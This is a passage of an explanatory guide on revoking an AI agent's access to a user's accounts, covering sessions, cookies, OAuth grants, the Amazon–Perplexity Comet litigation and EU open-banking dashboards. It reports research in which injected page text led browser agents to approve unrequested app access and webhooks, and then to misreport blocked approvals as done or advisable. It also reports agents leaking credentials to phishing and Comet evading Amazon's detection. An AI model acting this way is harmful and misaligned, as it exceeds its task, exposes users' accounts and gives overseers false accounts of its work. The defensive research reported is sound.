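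"Sign out all other devices" is the wrong button here. If Ruth presses it on the laptop, the site ends her phone's session and keeps the laptop's, which the agent is using.

### A copied cookie

An operator might copy a user's session cookie so that the agent can work while the user's laptop is closed, without asking for the password. Thieves also copy cookies to get into accounts without a password. In either case, quitting a program on the laptop may not stop a browser in a data centre from using the copy. The user can end the agent's task through the operator, but the operator may still have the cookie in storage.

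Some copied sessions stop working early. A site may ask for the password again when one session switches back and forth between Ruth's home and a distant data centre. The device-bound sessions that NIST mentions would make the copy useless from the start. A site with neither protection treats the two browsers as one, and its list of devices will probably show a single entry.

How the site signs a user out matters more here than in the other two cases. If it cancels the session record, every copy of the cookie stops working at the next request. If it only tells Ruth's browser to delete its cookie, she sees the sign-in page, but the remote browser keeps using an identifier that the server still accepts. Other sites keep no session record and put signed details in the cookie itself. Like a self-contained access token, such a cookie stays valid until it expires, unless the server keeps a list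 of cancelled cookies.

On a site that cancels sessions properly, a copied cookie is easier to deal with than an agent in Ruth's own browser. She signs out everywhere and then signs in again, which gives her a new cookie with a new identifier. The remote browser has only the old cookie, which the site no longer accepts. Ruth loses access for about a minute and also has to sign in again on her phone. Before she signs out, she needs to remove whatever program copied the first cookie, or it may copy the new one.

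### An agent that has the password

An agent that signed in with Ruth's password has its own session. This is the only arrangement in which the service can end the agent's access without ending hers. If the site lists sessions, she can pick the agent's and end it. An agent whose browser runs in a data centre may be easy to spot, because the list shows a city she has never visited. An agent that runs on her own laptop may appear as the same kind of computer in the same place. If she can't tell which session is the agent's, she can end every session except the one she is using, but she will then have to sign in again on her phone.

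The cut lasts only until the agent signs in again, which it can do in seconds. Nobody has to intend any harm, since a program built to finish its task may handle an unexpected sign-in page like any other form. Ruth therefore has to change the password as well, and the order matters:

1. At 10:10, Ruth ends the agent's session.
2. At 10:11, the agent signs in again with the old password.
3. At 10:12, Ruth changes the password.

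If the site doesn't end open sessions when a password changes, the session from 10:11 continues, and the agent is still in Ruth's account even though she took both of the right steps. If she changes the password first and then ends the session, the agent can't use the old password to open a new session between the two steps.

All of this applies even if the agent can't read the password. Some operators store passwords so that software can enter them without the AI model seeing them, which helps against leaks, but the agent can still sign in. But if Ruth typed the password into the agent's remote browser herself and nothing stored it, the agent has its own session and can't open another, so ending that session is enough.

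### Which sites end sessions when the password changes

Much of the table depends on what a site does with open sessions after a password change. The best available measurement is in *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities* (2026), for which Krause, Suray and colleagues created accounts on 111 top-ranked websites between September 2024 and February 2025. On 96 of these, a signed-in user could change the password directly. The other 15 sent the user through the forgotten-password process.

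Two researchers separately went through each site with a fresh browser profile. They signed in, found the form, changed the password and recorded what happened. Three of the items on their list concern sessions:

| Item | What counted as "yes" | Password changes (of 96) | Resets of forgotten passwords (of 109) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions end | The site tells the user so | 8 | 7 |
| Other sessions end, but the user's own stays | The site tells the user so | 12 | 4 |
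| The current session ends without warning | The researcher was suddenly signed out | 21 | Not applicable |

The two researchers agreed on 98.2% of their first codings for password changes, so the concern is the definitions rather than careless coding. The first two items record a message on the screen, and the procedure doesn't include checking a second browser to see whether its session survived. A site that ended every other session without showing a message would count as "no" on both items.

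Krause and colleagues cite the 8 of 96 as evidence that sessions on other devices usually remain valid after a password update. They may well be right, but the coding shows only that few sites tell users they are ending those sessions. The 21 unannounced sign-outs are direct observations. A site that signs out the person who has just changed the password has probably ended the other sessions too, since sparing them would make little sense. If no site falls into two groups, that leaves 55 where the user stayed signed in and read nothing about other sessions, and these figures don't show what happened to an agent's session there.

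Ruth would have had to sign in again on 29 of the 96 sites, or 30%. The 12 sites that keep the user's session and end the rest would cut off an agent that signed in with her password, without signing her out. They would not cut off an agent in her own browser, because it shares the session they keep. An agent using a copied cookie would also keep its access, unless the site also replaced the cookie in Ruth's browser.

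Krause and colleagues recommend that when a user changes their password, sites list the user's other sessions, tokens and cookies and offer to revoke them. They prefer this to a fixed rule because people change passwords for different reasons, and someone making a routine change may not want to sign in again on four devices. For Ruth, an option with a list is better than a forced sign-out if she can understand the list. The paper cites earlier studies that found account security pages inconsistent and ineffective, with logs that even experts struggled to follow.

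The figures cover new accounts on popular sites in desktop browsers. The researchers excluded 291 other sites, some because they couldn't open a free account, and they don't name the sites with problems. But Ruth can test her travel site in five minutes by signing in with two browsers, changing the password in one, and reloading a page in the other to see whether she is still signed in. The test covers only sessions, and access she has granted to other programs may survive the password change.

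### Getting back in through the mailbox

Changing the travel site's password doesn't help much if the agent can still read Ruth's mail. To reset a forgotten password, a site typically sends a link or a code to the account's email address. Of the 109 reset processes that Krause and colleagues examined, 51 then signed the user in automatically. On four sites, the emailed link opened a session straight away. An agent with access to the mailbox could use the link or code to choose a new password and lock Ruth out of her account.

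Extra checks at sign-in may not stop it either. Some sites ask for further proof when a sign-in looks unusual. In this study, the proof was most often a code sent by email, which 19 of the 96 sites requested, while only two sent a text message. Ruth should therefore cut off the agent's access to her mailbox before its access to the travel site, even if the travel site is where it did the damage.

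An agent with a session but no password might also be able to change the password from inside the account. Of the 96 sites, 80 prevented this by asking for the current password. Eleven sites, possibly including some of those 80, asked users to verify their identity before they could reach the form, so at least five sites had neither check. Thirty-four of the 96 sent no notification that the password had changed, so Ruth might not find out until her next sign-in fails.

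If an agent has passwords for many sites, changing them all can take its user hours. On the 111 sites studied, reaching the password-change form took two to six steps, and no two sites had the same process. Only six supported a proposed standard address that takes a browser or password manager to the form. The password manager Dashlane offered automatic password changes from 2014 but stopped in 2022 because sites kept changing their forms.

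### Earlier evidence on sessions that outlive a password

Old sessions can survive a password reset, a problem researchers found before AI agents became a concern. *Pre-hijacked accounts* (Sudhodanan and Paverd, 2022) describes attacks that begin before the victim has an account. In one, the attacker opens an account with the victim's email address and stays signed in. The victim later tries to join, learns that the account exists, and resets its password. If the site doesn't end earlier sessions, the attacker still has access to the account, while the victim believes they alone control it.

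This attack works only on sites that allow several sessions at once and don't end old ones by default after a reset. Sudhodanan and Paverd examined 75 popular services and found at least 35 vulnerable to one or more of five attacks, including this one. The other four rely on different weaknesses, so some of the 35 may not leave sessions open after a reset. But they describe all five attacks as possible in real services, so sessions did outlive a reset on at least some. This is firmer evidence than an absent message, though it is older and less precise.

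Single sign-on lets a user sign in to one site with an account at another, but each site keeps its own session. If Ruth chooses "Sign in with Google" on the travel site, Google sends the site proof of her identity, and the site checks it and opens a session. Signing out of Google or changing her Google password doesn't by itself end that session. Ruth also has to end the agent's session at the travel site, where she may never have set a password.

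Sudhodanan and Paverd also describe an earlier attack by Ghasemisharif and colleagues that worked in the other direction. The attacker took over a victim's single sign-on account, used it to open accounts at services the victim hadn't joined yet, and came back after the victim began using them.

### Perplexity's Comet in Amazon customers' sessions

Amazon has had to deal with an agent that runs in its customers' own browsers. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the dispute by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon, so Amazon's servers would normally have one session for each customer, whether the person or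 the assistant was clicking.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser identifies itself, that would have shown when the assistant was active. With that string, Amazon could have refused the assistant's requests while still answering the customer's in the same session. It could also have kept the assistant out of the store altogether, as it wanted to. This method works only for agents whose makers choose to send an honest string.

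Without it, Amazon had poor options. Ending the session would have signed the customer out, and the assistant would have been back after the next sign-in. Suspending the account would have locked out both the assistant and the customer, as Google's suspensions did to OpenClaw users. Amazon tried to detect the assistant instead. According to its complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon introduced a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts, and Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours.

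Perplexity was much better placed to cut off the agent. The assistant can't work without instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity could have stopped sending them for Amazon's pages. Customers would have stayed signed in and could still have shopped by hand, even in Comet. Amazon had no technical means of making Perplexity do this, so it turned to legal action. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" Amazon's identification of the agent and so interfering with Amazon's management of security risks. Amazon sued in November.

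Amazon's central demand in the complaint, as quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, is that agents "transparently identify themselves" when they enter customers' accounts. Amazon gives both security and commercial reasons. In the letter, it also complains that Comet makes shopping worse, for example by not offering to add products to an existing delivery. A customer who chose to shop that way might disagree that this is harmful, but Amazon would still need a way to tell a hijacked agent from its user.

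### An injunction that never took effect

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agents from protected areas of Amazon's store while the case continues, according to Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that she found Amazon would probably succeed under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart, because Perplexity had accessed password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation.

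Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where two judges soon suspended the court order that was supposed to replace a technical cut-off. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported the suspension on 17 March. Ballard Spahr note that such stays prevented the injunction from ever taking effect.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person or a legal entity. They called Comet's assistant "a tool, not a person". Because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, the judges concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers, with help. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for shopping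 with an AI assistant.

For the purposes of this law, then, the court treated the agent's requests as the user's, which is how they appeared in Amazon's session records. The EFF, a digital rights group that had argued for this result, called it right "as both a legal and technical matter". The ruling describes Comet's design accurately, but that design also put the assistant outside Amazon's control, and the ruling gives other developers a reason to build agents the same way.

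### Remedies the Ninth Circuit left open

*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes passages that limit the court's ruling. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for wrongful harm). In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users".

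The National Law Review notes that the judges also did not decide whether different facts could show that Perplexity controlled the assistant closely enough to "gain entry" to Amazon's servers itself. An agent that runs in a remote browser with a copied cookie or a stored password would raise that question directly, because the operator's machine, not the customer's, would contact Amazon.

Enforcing terms of service against customers falls on the human, just as ending their sessions does. Amazon could warn customers who use an agent, suspend them or conceivably sue them. Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's post, writes that if contracts can forbid agents everywhere, people may unknowingly break the rules on sites they visit every day. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon's wishes, since Amazon had stated them clearly.

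Claims against the developer would be more selective, since a developer can switch off its agent without affecting anyone's account. Goldman cites as precedent a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several grounds against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. Ropes & Gray cite the dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ. LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ under the CFAA but later won on its user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Neither case involved an AI agent using a customer's session, and contract claims against Perplexity may depend on whether it ever accepted Amazon's terms.

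### The case after August 2026

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Comet could therefore keep shopping at Amazon while the lawsuit continued in the lower court. The article also quotes the August opinion's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

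On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law instead of hacking law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet works, because the August decision depended on how the software was described to the court.

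The evening before, Amazon had begun to block another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to the store began to see a popup saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said that the assistant uses what people share from secure storage and "has no visibility into people's passwords".

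Both companies could be right, since software can enter a password that its AI model never sees. If Muse signs in that way, Amazon may have a separate session to end, though the agent could open another. The popup also shows that Amazon could recognise at least some of Muse's visits without an identifying string. Such a block stops the agent's visit without affecting the customer's account, so it is more selective than any relief a court has granted Amazon. It lasts until Meta changes the software enough to avoid detection, as Perplexity allegedly did within a day.

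The lower court heard Perplexity's motion to dismiss the amended suit on 20 November. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judge indicated at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. On 1 December, the judge dismissed some claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). Both positions would fit the August decision if the employees used Amazon's site themselves and the mobile version sends requests to Amazon through Perplexity's servers instead of from the customer's device.

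## Access that an agent creates before it is cut off

Suppose that on Monday, an agent running in Ruth's browser approves an itinerary app's request to read her email. She then correctly cuts off the agent by removing the extension, changing her mail password and ending every session. The itinerary app may still be reading her mail on Wednesday, because the approval gave the app its own grant and tokens, which don't depend on her session.

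### What can outlast the session

Attackers were getting access this way before AI agents existed, by tricking people into approving malicious apps. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* warns administrators that resetting the user's password or requiring multi-factor authentication doesn't stop such an app, because the app is external to the organisation and has its own permission. Google's *Identify and secure compromised accounts*, a checklist for company administrators, says some OAuth applications lose access after a password reset, but it still lists revoking their tokens as a separate step.

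An agent can also register a webhook, an address to which a service sends a message whenever something happens in an account. Whoever runs that address never signs in, so they won't appear in any list of sessions. GitHub's *Preventing unauthorized access* warns that an attacker could use a webhook to intercept the code that people send to a project. A forwarding rule in a mailbox similarly sends incoming messages to another address. If Ruth's agent created one, her client's messages will keep going to the stranger's address after the agent is cut off.

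An agent could also create a key, such as a GitHub deploy key, which gives a server access to a project's code. According to GitHub's *Repository deploy keys are controlled by enterprise and organization policy* (2024), these keys exist "outside of a user context" and can't be set to expire. Revoking the credential used to create a key doesn't always delete the key. GitHub's *Deploy keys* explains that revoking an OAuth app's token also deletes any deploy key created with it, while revoking a user's token for a GitHub App, the company's other kind of integration, leaves the key working. Deleting a personal access token deletes its deploy keys too, but regenerating the token doesn't, so someone who regenerates a leaked token could leave an intruder's key in place.

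An agent can use a key to obtain access that outlasts the key. Google Cloud warns that nobody can revoke the access tokens it issues to service accounts, the identities that programs use there. These tokens last up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has extended the limit, even if an administrator has disabled the key used to obtain them.

### Approvals that the task never mentioned

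In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Md Imran Hossen measured how readily browser agents create such access when text on a web page prompts them to. He built the agents on an open-source framework, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and ran them in June 2026. There were two scenarios:

- The user asked for a summary of a page. Text on the page presented an access request from another program as something to clear first, and linked to the approval screen.
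- The user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, without naming a web address. The guide supplied an outside address to receive the account's billing events.

Neither task authorised the approval or the address, but the agents completed the action in all 73 runs, 53 with the access request and 20 with the webhook. The text contained no instruction to ignore the user, and in their final reports the agents described the approval as progress on the task.

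In 92 runs where harmless text replaced the planted text, no agent attempted either action. That comparison is weaker for the access request, because the harmless page had no link to the approval screen. In 20 of the webhook runs, however, the link to the settings page was still there, and the agents did not change the settings. The planted text therefore seems to have caused the difference.

Hossen calls the agent a "confused deputy", a term from 1988 for a program that uses one party's authority on a target chosen by another. In the original example, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user named that file as the place for its output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Similarly, the agent uses the authority of Ruth's session to approve an app specified by the web page.

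### Telling the model, or checking at the service

One defence was an instruction telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. The model still completed the approval in 7 of 10 runs. With the same instruction, it did so in only 1 of 10 runs when the pages labelled the parties and used standard OAuth wording, so a developer who tested only on those pages would have thought the instruction worked well.

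The other defence was a check at the service. Before the agent opened any page, the service received a list of what the user's task authorised, either a named program and account or an exact web address. It then refused any approval or registration that wasn't on the list. For a task that asked only for a summary, the list was empty.

With this check in place, the agents still submitted the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, often more than once, and the service rejected all 103 submissions. It accepted the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

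The list has to be specific. In one test, the user approved a program for an archive account, but the page requested access to the main account. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the page's request in all five runs, and a list that named only the program would have allowed it. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs. A specific list also takes the user some effort, because "do whatever setup the guide says" doesn't authorise any address, even a legitimate one.

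The agents' reports were unreliable after a rejection too. In 49 of the 53 blocked access requests, the agent's final answer recommended granting the access as a next step, and in two others it claimed that the approval had gone through. If Ruth followed the recommendation, she would give the stranger's program access herself. To see what the agent approved, she should check the service's list of apps rather than the agent's summary.

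### How far the result applies

Hossen ran all of this on his own server, which had no login, issued no access tokens and sent no billing events. The 73 completions are therefore approvals and registrations that no one used to take data. The check also had an advantage over a real mail service because it received the user's task directly, in one of two fixed forms. Ruth's mail service has no information about what she asked her agent to do or whether the agent is the one clicking.

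The rate also depends on the model and the wording. On the labelled pages, without any defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the approval in all 10 runs and the older gpt-5.4 in 4 of 10. The result shows that these agents could make the mistake every time on a particular set of pages, but not how often agents make it on the open web.

The server also never asked the user to prove their identity again before an approval, though some real services do. GitHub's *Sudo mode* describes a new identity check before a signed-in user can authorise an outside application, add certain keys, create a personal token or change a webhook. An agent with only the user's session could not pass this check. But a successful check also covers further sensitive actions for two hours, and each of those actions restarts the two hours. An agent sharing the browser could therefore act just after its user had confirmed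 something else. An agent that has the password could also pass the check without the user.

In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the security company Varonis emailed an OpenClaw agent a request to sign in to a malicious app through Google's real consent process. The agent checked where the process would send it, judged the site suspicious and stopped before approving. In another test, though, someone posing as a team leader emailed from an outside address and asked for access to a test system. The agent searched the mailbox and sent back cloud keys, database passwords and server credentials, even when its instructions told it to verify identities first. Varonis ran its tests with two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and doesn't say how many times it repeated them.

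### Secrets that the agent gives away

Okta, which sells identity management to companies, found the same weakness in its own tests of OpenClaw. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, report several disclosures:

- An agent running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a model without the usual safety training, had to fill in an inquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. It put its whole store of credentials in the email field, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub personal access token.
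- An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a Wi-Fi password from the Mac's password store and sent it through the messaging service Telegram. The user had previously told the Mac always to allow that kind of access.
- Over several steps, testers got an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reveal an OAuth token. They assumed that an attacker had already taken over the Telegram account that controlled it.
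- Another agent handed over the refresh token for a test Gmail account when asked, then warned that this was unsafe and that the user should revoke the token.

Some agents refused. Those built on Claude models often recognised a suspicious request and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Jeremy Kirk says an attacker has to work "long and slow" to trick an agent. Nobody had to trick the agent in the form example, but few people would choose the model used there for handling passwords. Kirk and Daly give no success rates, and Okta has a product to sell. Their account is good evidence that an agent can disclose whatever it can read, but little evidence of how often one will.

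Removing the agent doesn't cancel the secrets it has disclosed, so Ruth has to replace each one at every service that accepts it, as Cloudflare did with the tokens in its stolen support cases. OpenClaw users might need to replace more secrets than they expect, because when OAuth isn't available, OpenClaw can keep secrets in an unencrypted settings file that the agent can read.

### An order for cleaning up

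Ruth should work from a device the agent has never used and note the name and date of each unfamiliar entry before deleting it.

| Step | Access it removes | Interruption to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent and remove its program or extension | Whatever it does through its own process | None, apart from losing the agent |
| 2. Change the mailbox password, then end all mailbox sessions | The agent's session and its ability to open another | Signs in again on every device |
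| 3. Remove unfamiliar recovery addresses, devices and sign-in methods | A way back in through a password reset | None |
| 4. Remove the agent's own grant and any unfamiliar app | Tokens under those grants, immediately or when they expire | None, unless the user removes an app they need |
| 5. Delete unfamiliar keys, personal tokens and app passwords | Programs that connect without a session | None, but a program using a deleted key stops |
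| 6. Delete unfamiliar forwarding rules, webhooks and collaborators | Copies of new messages and events, and access for invited people | None |
| 7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for each other account the agent could use | The same routes in those accounts | Signs in again at each service |
| 8. Replace every secret the agent could read | Use of any copies it disclosed | Anything using the old secret stops until updated |
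| 9. Check the logs and settings again the next day | Nothing directly, but it can reveal a missed route | None |

Ruth should end the sessions before she removes the apps, because an agent that is still signed in could approve a new app while she is deleting the old one. She should also delete any forwarding rule before she starts on the travel site, since the rule could send that site's password-reset link to the stranger. If she knows that the agent has disclosed something more dangerous than her mail, such as a client's cloud keys, she should replace it right after step 1. In OpenClaw's *Operator incident response*, the operator also stops the program before replacing its credentials.

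If the agent only ever had its own OAuth grant, never a password or session, Ruth can skip step 2. She still has to replace any secrets in the messages it could read, and check for forwarding rules if the grant let the agent change settings.

App passwords, which let older programs sign in to an account, are easy to miss. According to Microsoft's *Responding to a compromised email account*, they keep working after the main password is reset, so the user has to delete them separately. The next-day check matters because Microsoft says an app approval can take from 30 minutes to 24 hours to appear in its audit log, so a log that shows no approvals at 10:30 doesn't rule out one made at 10:05.

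Administrators can take a faster but much more disruptive first step, which both Microsoft and Google recommend: disabling or suspending a compromised account before investigating it. Google's suspension resets the user's sign-in cookies and OAuth tokens, so it would stop the agent, the itinerary app and Ruth at once. Ruth couldn't work until the administrator restored the account, and somebody would still have to remove the app passwords and check the forwarding settings.

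That makes sense if a stranger has Ruth's password or a copy of her session. If the only problem is one app that the agent approved, the administrator can remove that app's permission and let Ruth keep working. Microsoft accepts disabling the user's sign-in as a short-term measure in such a case, though it acknowledges the lost productivity. It advises against turning off third-party apps for the whole organisation.

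## How bank data aggregators moved from shared passwords to tokens

Budgeting apps faced the problem of shared credentials long before AI agents did. An app that shows a customer's spending across several accounts has to read balances and transactions at each bank. Many apps buy this data from an aggregator, a company that collects it from many banks. Under the old method, the aggregator asked for the customer's online banking password, stored it, and used a program to sign in and copy the figures from the pages the customer sees. The industry calls this screen scraping.

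Suppose Ruth gave her bank password to three apps: one for budgeting, one for preparing her tax return and one for paying her suppliers. She now wants to stop using the budgeting app and keep the other two.

### Removing one app of three

Ruth can close her account with the budgeting app and ask it to forget the password. If she doesn't trust it to do so, she has to change the password at the bank. All three apps then fail at their next sign-in, and she has to type the new password into the two she wants to keep. Whether a session that is already open survives the change depends on the bank. The apps, including the one she is trying to remove, may also keep trying the old password, and a bank that locks an account after several wrong attempts could then lock her out.

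If the apps use tokens instead, each has its own grant at the bank, and she can cancel one without touching her password.

| | Apps that store Ruth's password | Apps with their own tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth removes the budgeting app at the bank | Not possible, because the bank has no entry for it | Only that app stops |
| Ruth changes her bank password | All three stop at their next sign-in | All three may carry on |
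| Work needed to keep the other two | She gives each the new password | None |
| What the bank can see | Ruth signing in, several times a day | Which company asked for which account |
| Data the app has already copied | Stays with the app until it deletes the data | The same, unless a rule requires deletion |

The second row can catch out people who still rely on changing the password.

One aggregator may serve both the budgeting app and the tax app, just as one OAuth client may cover several agents. If the bank's list names only the aggregator, removing that entry may disconnect both apps.

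### What the EU's permission dashboards would do

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), from 2015, gave outside companies the right to access customers' payment accounts. Its successor, the Payment Services Regulation (PSR), covers both account information services, which read data, as Ruth's budgeting app does, and payment initiation services, which start payments from the account. The negotiators' final compromise text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires most banks to run a dedicated interface for these companies and most of those companies to use it.

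The text says companies should never practise screen scraping, which it describes as access "without proper identification". The objection is therefore to programs that hide who they are, not to the use of the customer's interface. Where a regulator has excused a bank from building a dedicated interface, outside companies may be able to use the customer's own, but they have to identify themselves and log the data they access. An agent that signs in to a bank with its user's password without identifying itself is screen scraping in this sense, although the rule would bind the agent's operator only if the operator provides one of these two services.

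These companies may still use a password or other login details that a bank issued to the customer, and the bank may not prevent this. A company may pass those details to the bank through a secure channel, but because it also identifies itself, the bank can distinguish it from Ruth.

Each bank must also put a dashboard in its website or app that lists every ongoing consent, but not one-off payments. Each entry shows the company, the account, the purpose, the types of data, the period of validity and the dates on which the company accessed the data. Ruth could use it to discover that an app she forgot about two years ago still reads her account every night. She can withdraw access from one company or all of them, at any time and free of charge.

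Suppose she withdraws the budgeting app's access at 10:10 on a Tuesday:

1. The bank tells the app without undue delay, and the app has to stop accessing and using her data.
2. Until 10:10 on Thursday, Ruth can restore the access from the dashboard. The app may not delete the data it already has during this time.
3. After that, the app must delete the data without undue delay, unless she has explicitly chosen to let it keep them.
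4. The dashboard keeps a record of the withdrawn consent for two years.

This goes much further than removing a linked app from a Google account, where the user still has to ask the app to delete their data. But the two-day wait suits someone who revoked access by mistake better than someone whose app is leaking data, because the app has to keep the data for two more days. The article on dashboards also sets no deadline in minutes for cutting off access, so a bank whose servers accept a token until it expires could leave access open after the user revokes it, as any other OAuth service could. An agent still working in Ruth's signed-in browser could presumably press the restore button too, unless the bank asks for fresh proof of identity.

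Ruth can withdraw consent to a single payment only until the payment becomes irrevocable. If she withdraws consent to a series, every later payment in it counts as unauthorised, and the bank must refund her by the end of the next business day unless it has grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence on her part. The bank can recover the money from the payment company if that company is liable. These rules don't stop a payment that is already in a queue, but they make the bank or the payment company bear the cost instead of Ruth. She has no such guarantee for the delegated hotel booking that continues after she removes her travel agent.

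### A list that depends on the apps

Ruth gives her consent to the app, and the text forbids the bank from verifying it. The app must report the consent to the bank, and the bank's dashboard shows only what the app has reported. With ordinary OAuth, the service itself records the grant when the user approves it.

The text lists checks on the customer's permission among the obstacles that banks may not create, because banks compete with many of these companies and could use such checks to put customers off. As a result, the dashboard could be incomplete or out of date if an app reports carelessly.

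The dashboard could also be out of date after Ruth withdraws her consent in the app instead of at the bank. The article on dashboards requires the bank to tell the app about a withdrawal made at the bank, and requires the app to tell the bank about a new consent. For a withdrawal made in the app, the article includes only a general duty to cooperate in keeping the dashboard current. Ruth would do better to use the bank's page, because the bank would then at least have a record of her decision.

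Copies of the data held by other companies are another weakness. When reporting a consent's purpose, the app should indicate whether it is collecting the data for the customer or to pass to a third party, which should help Ruth recognise an aggregator. The company whose access she withdrew must delete the data, but the article doesn't mention other companies that have already received the data from it.

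### Rules that are not yet in force

Banks don't have to offer these dashboards yet. The Council adopted its position on the package by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, warned that "nothing is law yet". The European Parliament still had to vote, and was expected to begin on 14 December, according to Dnews' Greek news report *Μετρητά χωρίς ΑΤΜ και επιστροφή χρημάτων στα θύματα τραπεζικής απάτης* (2026). The regulation will enter into force on the twentieth day after publication and apply 21 months later, according to Mondaq's *The New EU Payments Rulebook (PSD3/PSR)*. Even if the EU publishes it around the new year, most of it will not apply until late 2028. Until then, banks and apps work under PSD2.

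Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives US consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised rules under it in October 2024, covering consumer credit cards and the everyday accounts people use to make electronic payments. Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* explains that opponents sued immediately. A federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rules, finding that they probably exceeded its authority and were arbitrary. The appeal is on hold while the CFPB rewrites the rules.

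In August 2025, the CFPB asked for comments on who may act as a consumer's representative, whether banks may charge for access, and whether the rules adequately address security and privacy. A year later, it sent a new proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations. Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review* notes that this review normally takes up to 90 days and comes before public comment, so a final rule was still some way off. Ward (2026) still described the rewrite as "forthcoming" on 1 September in *What Nonbank Lenders Should Watch In 'Open Banking' Redo*.

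While the injunction lasts, an American customer who wants to disconnect one app depends largely on what her bank and the app choose to offer. Some states are considering their own rules.

### Counting the customers who withdraw

A dashboard helps only people who look at it. In its text, the Council of the EU acknowledges a "data gap" that prevents any effective measurement of how many people use open banking, the general name for this kind of access. The gap also makes it hard to know how often customers withdraw consent, because an EU-wide withdrawal rate would require a count of the consents in force.

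The regulation should produce better figures. Banks would have to give national regulators data on outside companies' access to accounts. The European Banking Authority would draft the standards specifying which data, and would report on the market every two years. It would be sensible to include withdrawals of permission, because banks will already have two years of them on their dashboards. A low withdrawal rate could still mean either that customers are content with their apps or that they have never found the dashboard.

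The second explanation is a concern because even experts in the earlier studies struggled to follow the logs on account security pages. The text requires banks to make the dashboard easy to find and its information clear. It also forbids them to prompt customers to withdraw a consent, and requires a standard warning that withdrawal may have consequences under the customer's contract with the app. The ban and the warning protect apps from banks that don't want customers to use them, but they could also make a worried customer hesitate to withdraw consent.

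### Who may refuse an app, and at what price

Banks have a strong security case against screen scraping, in which an app stores the customer's password and logs in as her. The password can open everything she can see and perhaps everything she can do, and a thief who steals it from the app can use it without the bank noticing. Under the new EU rules, an account information service may access only the accounts the customer designated and must identify itself each time it connects. The bank can therefore block a company that misbehaves without locking out the customer or her other apps.

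Apps worry that the bank can use the same switch against a company that has done nothing wrong. An app with a customer's password could get in whenever the customer could, but an app that uses a dedicated interface depends on a system that a competitor builds and maintains. Experience under PSD2 gives this worry some support. In an interview in *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR* (Ifrim, 2026), Scott McInnes of the law firm Bird & Bird says that banks' interfaces sometimes were unreliable, provided incomplete data or made logging in too cumbersome. Regulators found the ban on obstacles hard to enforce consistently.

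McInnes also gives the banks' side. PSD2 made them build infrastructure largely for potential competitors without letting them charge for it, which "naturally encouraged minimum compliance".

The PSR keeps access free but limits the ways in which a bank can be unhelpful:

- **Refusal.** A bank may deny a company access only for documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access. It has to tell the customer, normally before the cut or immediately after it, and report the incident to the regulator.
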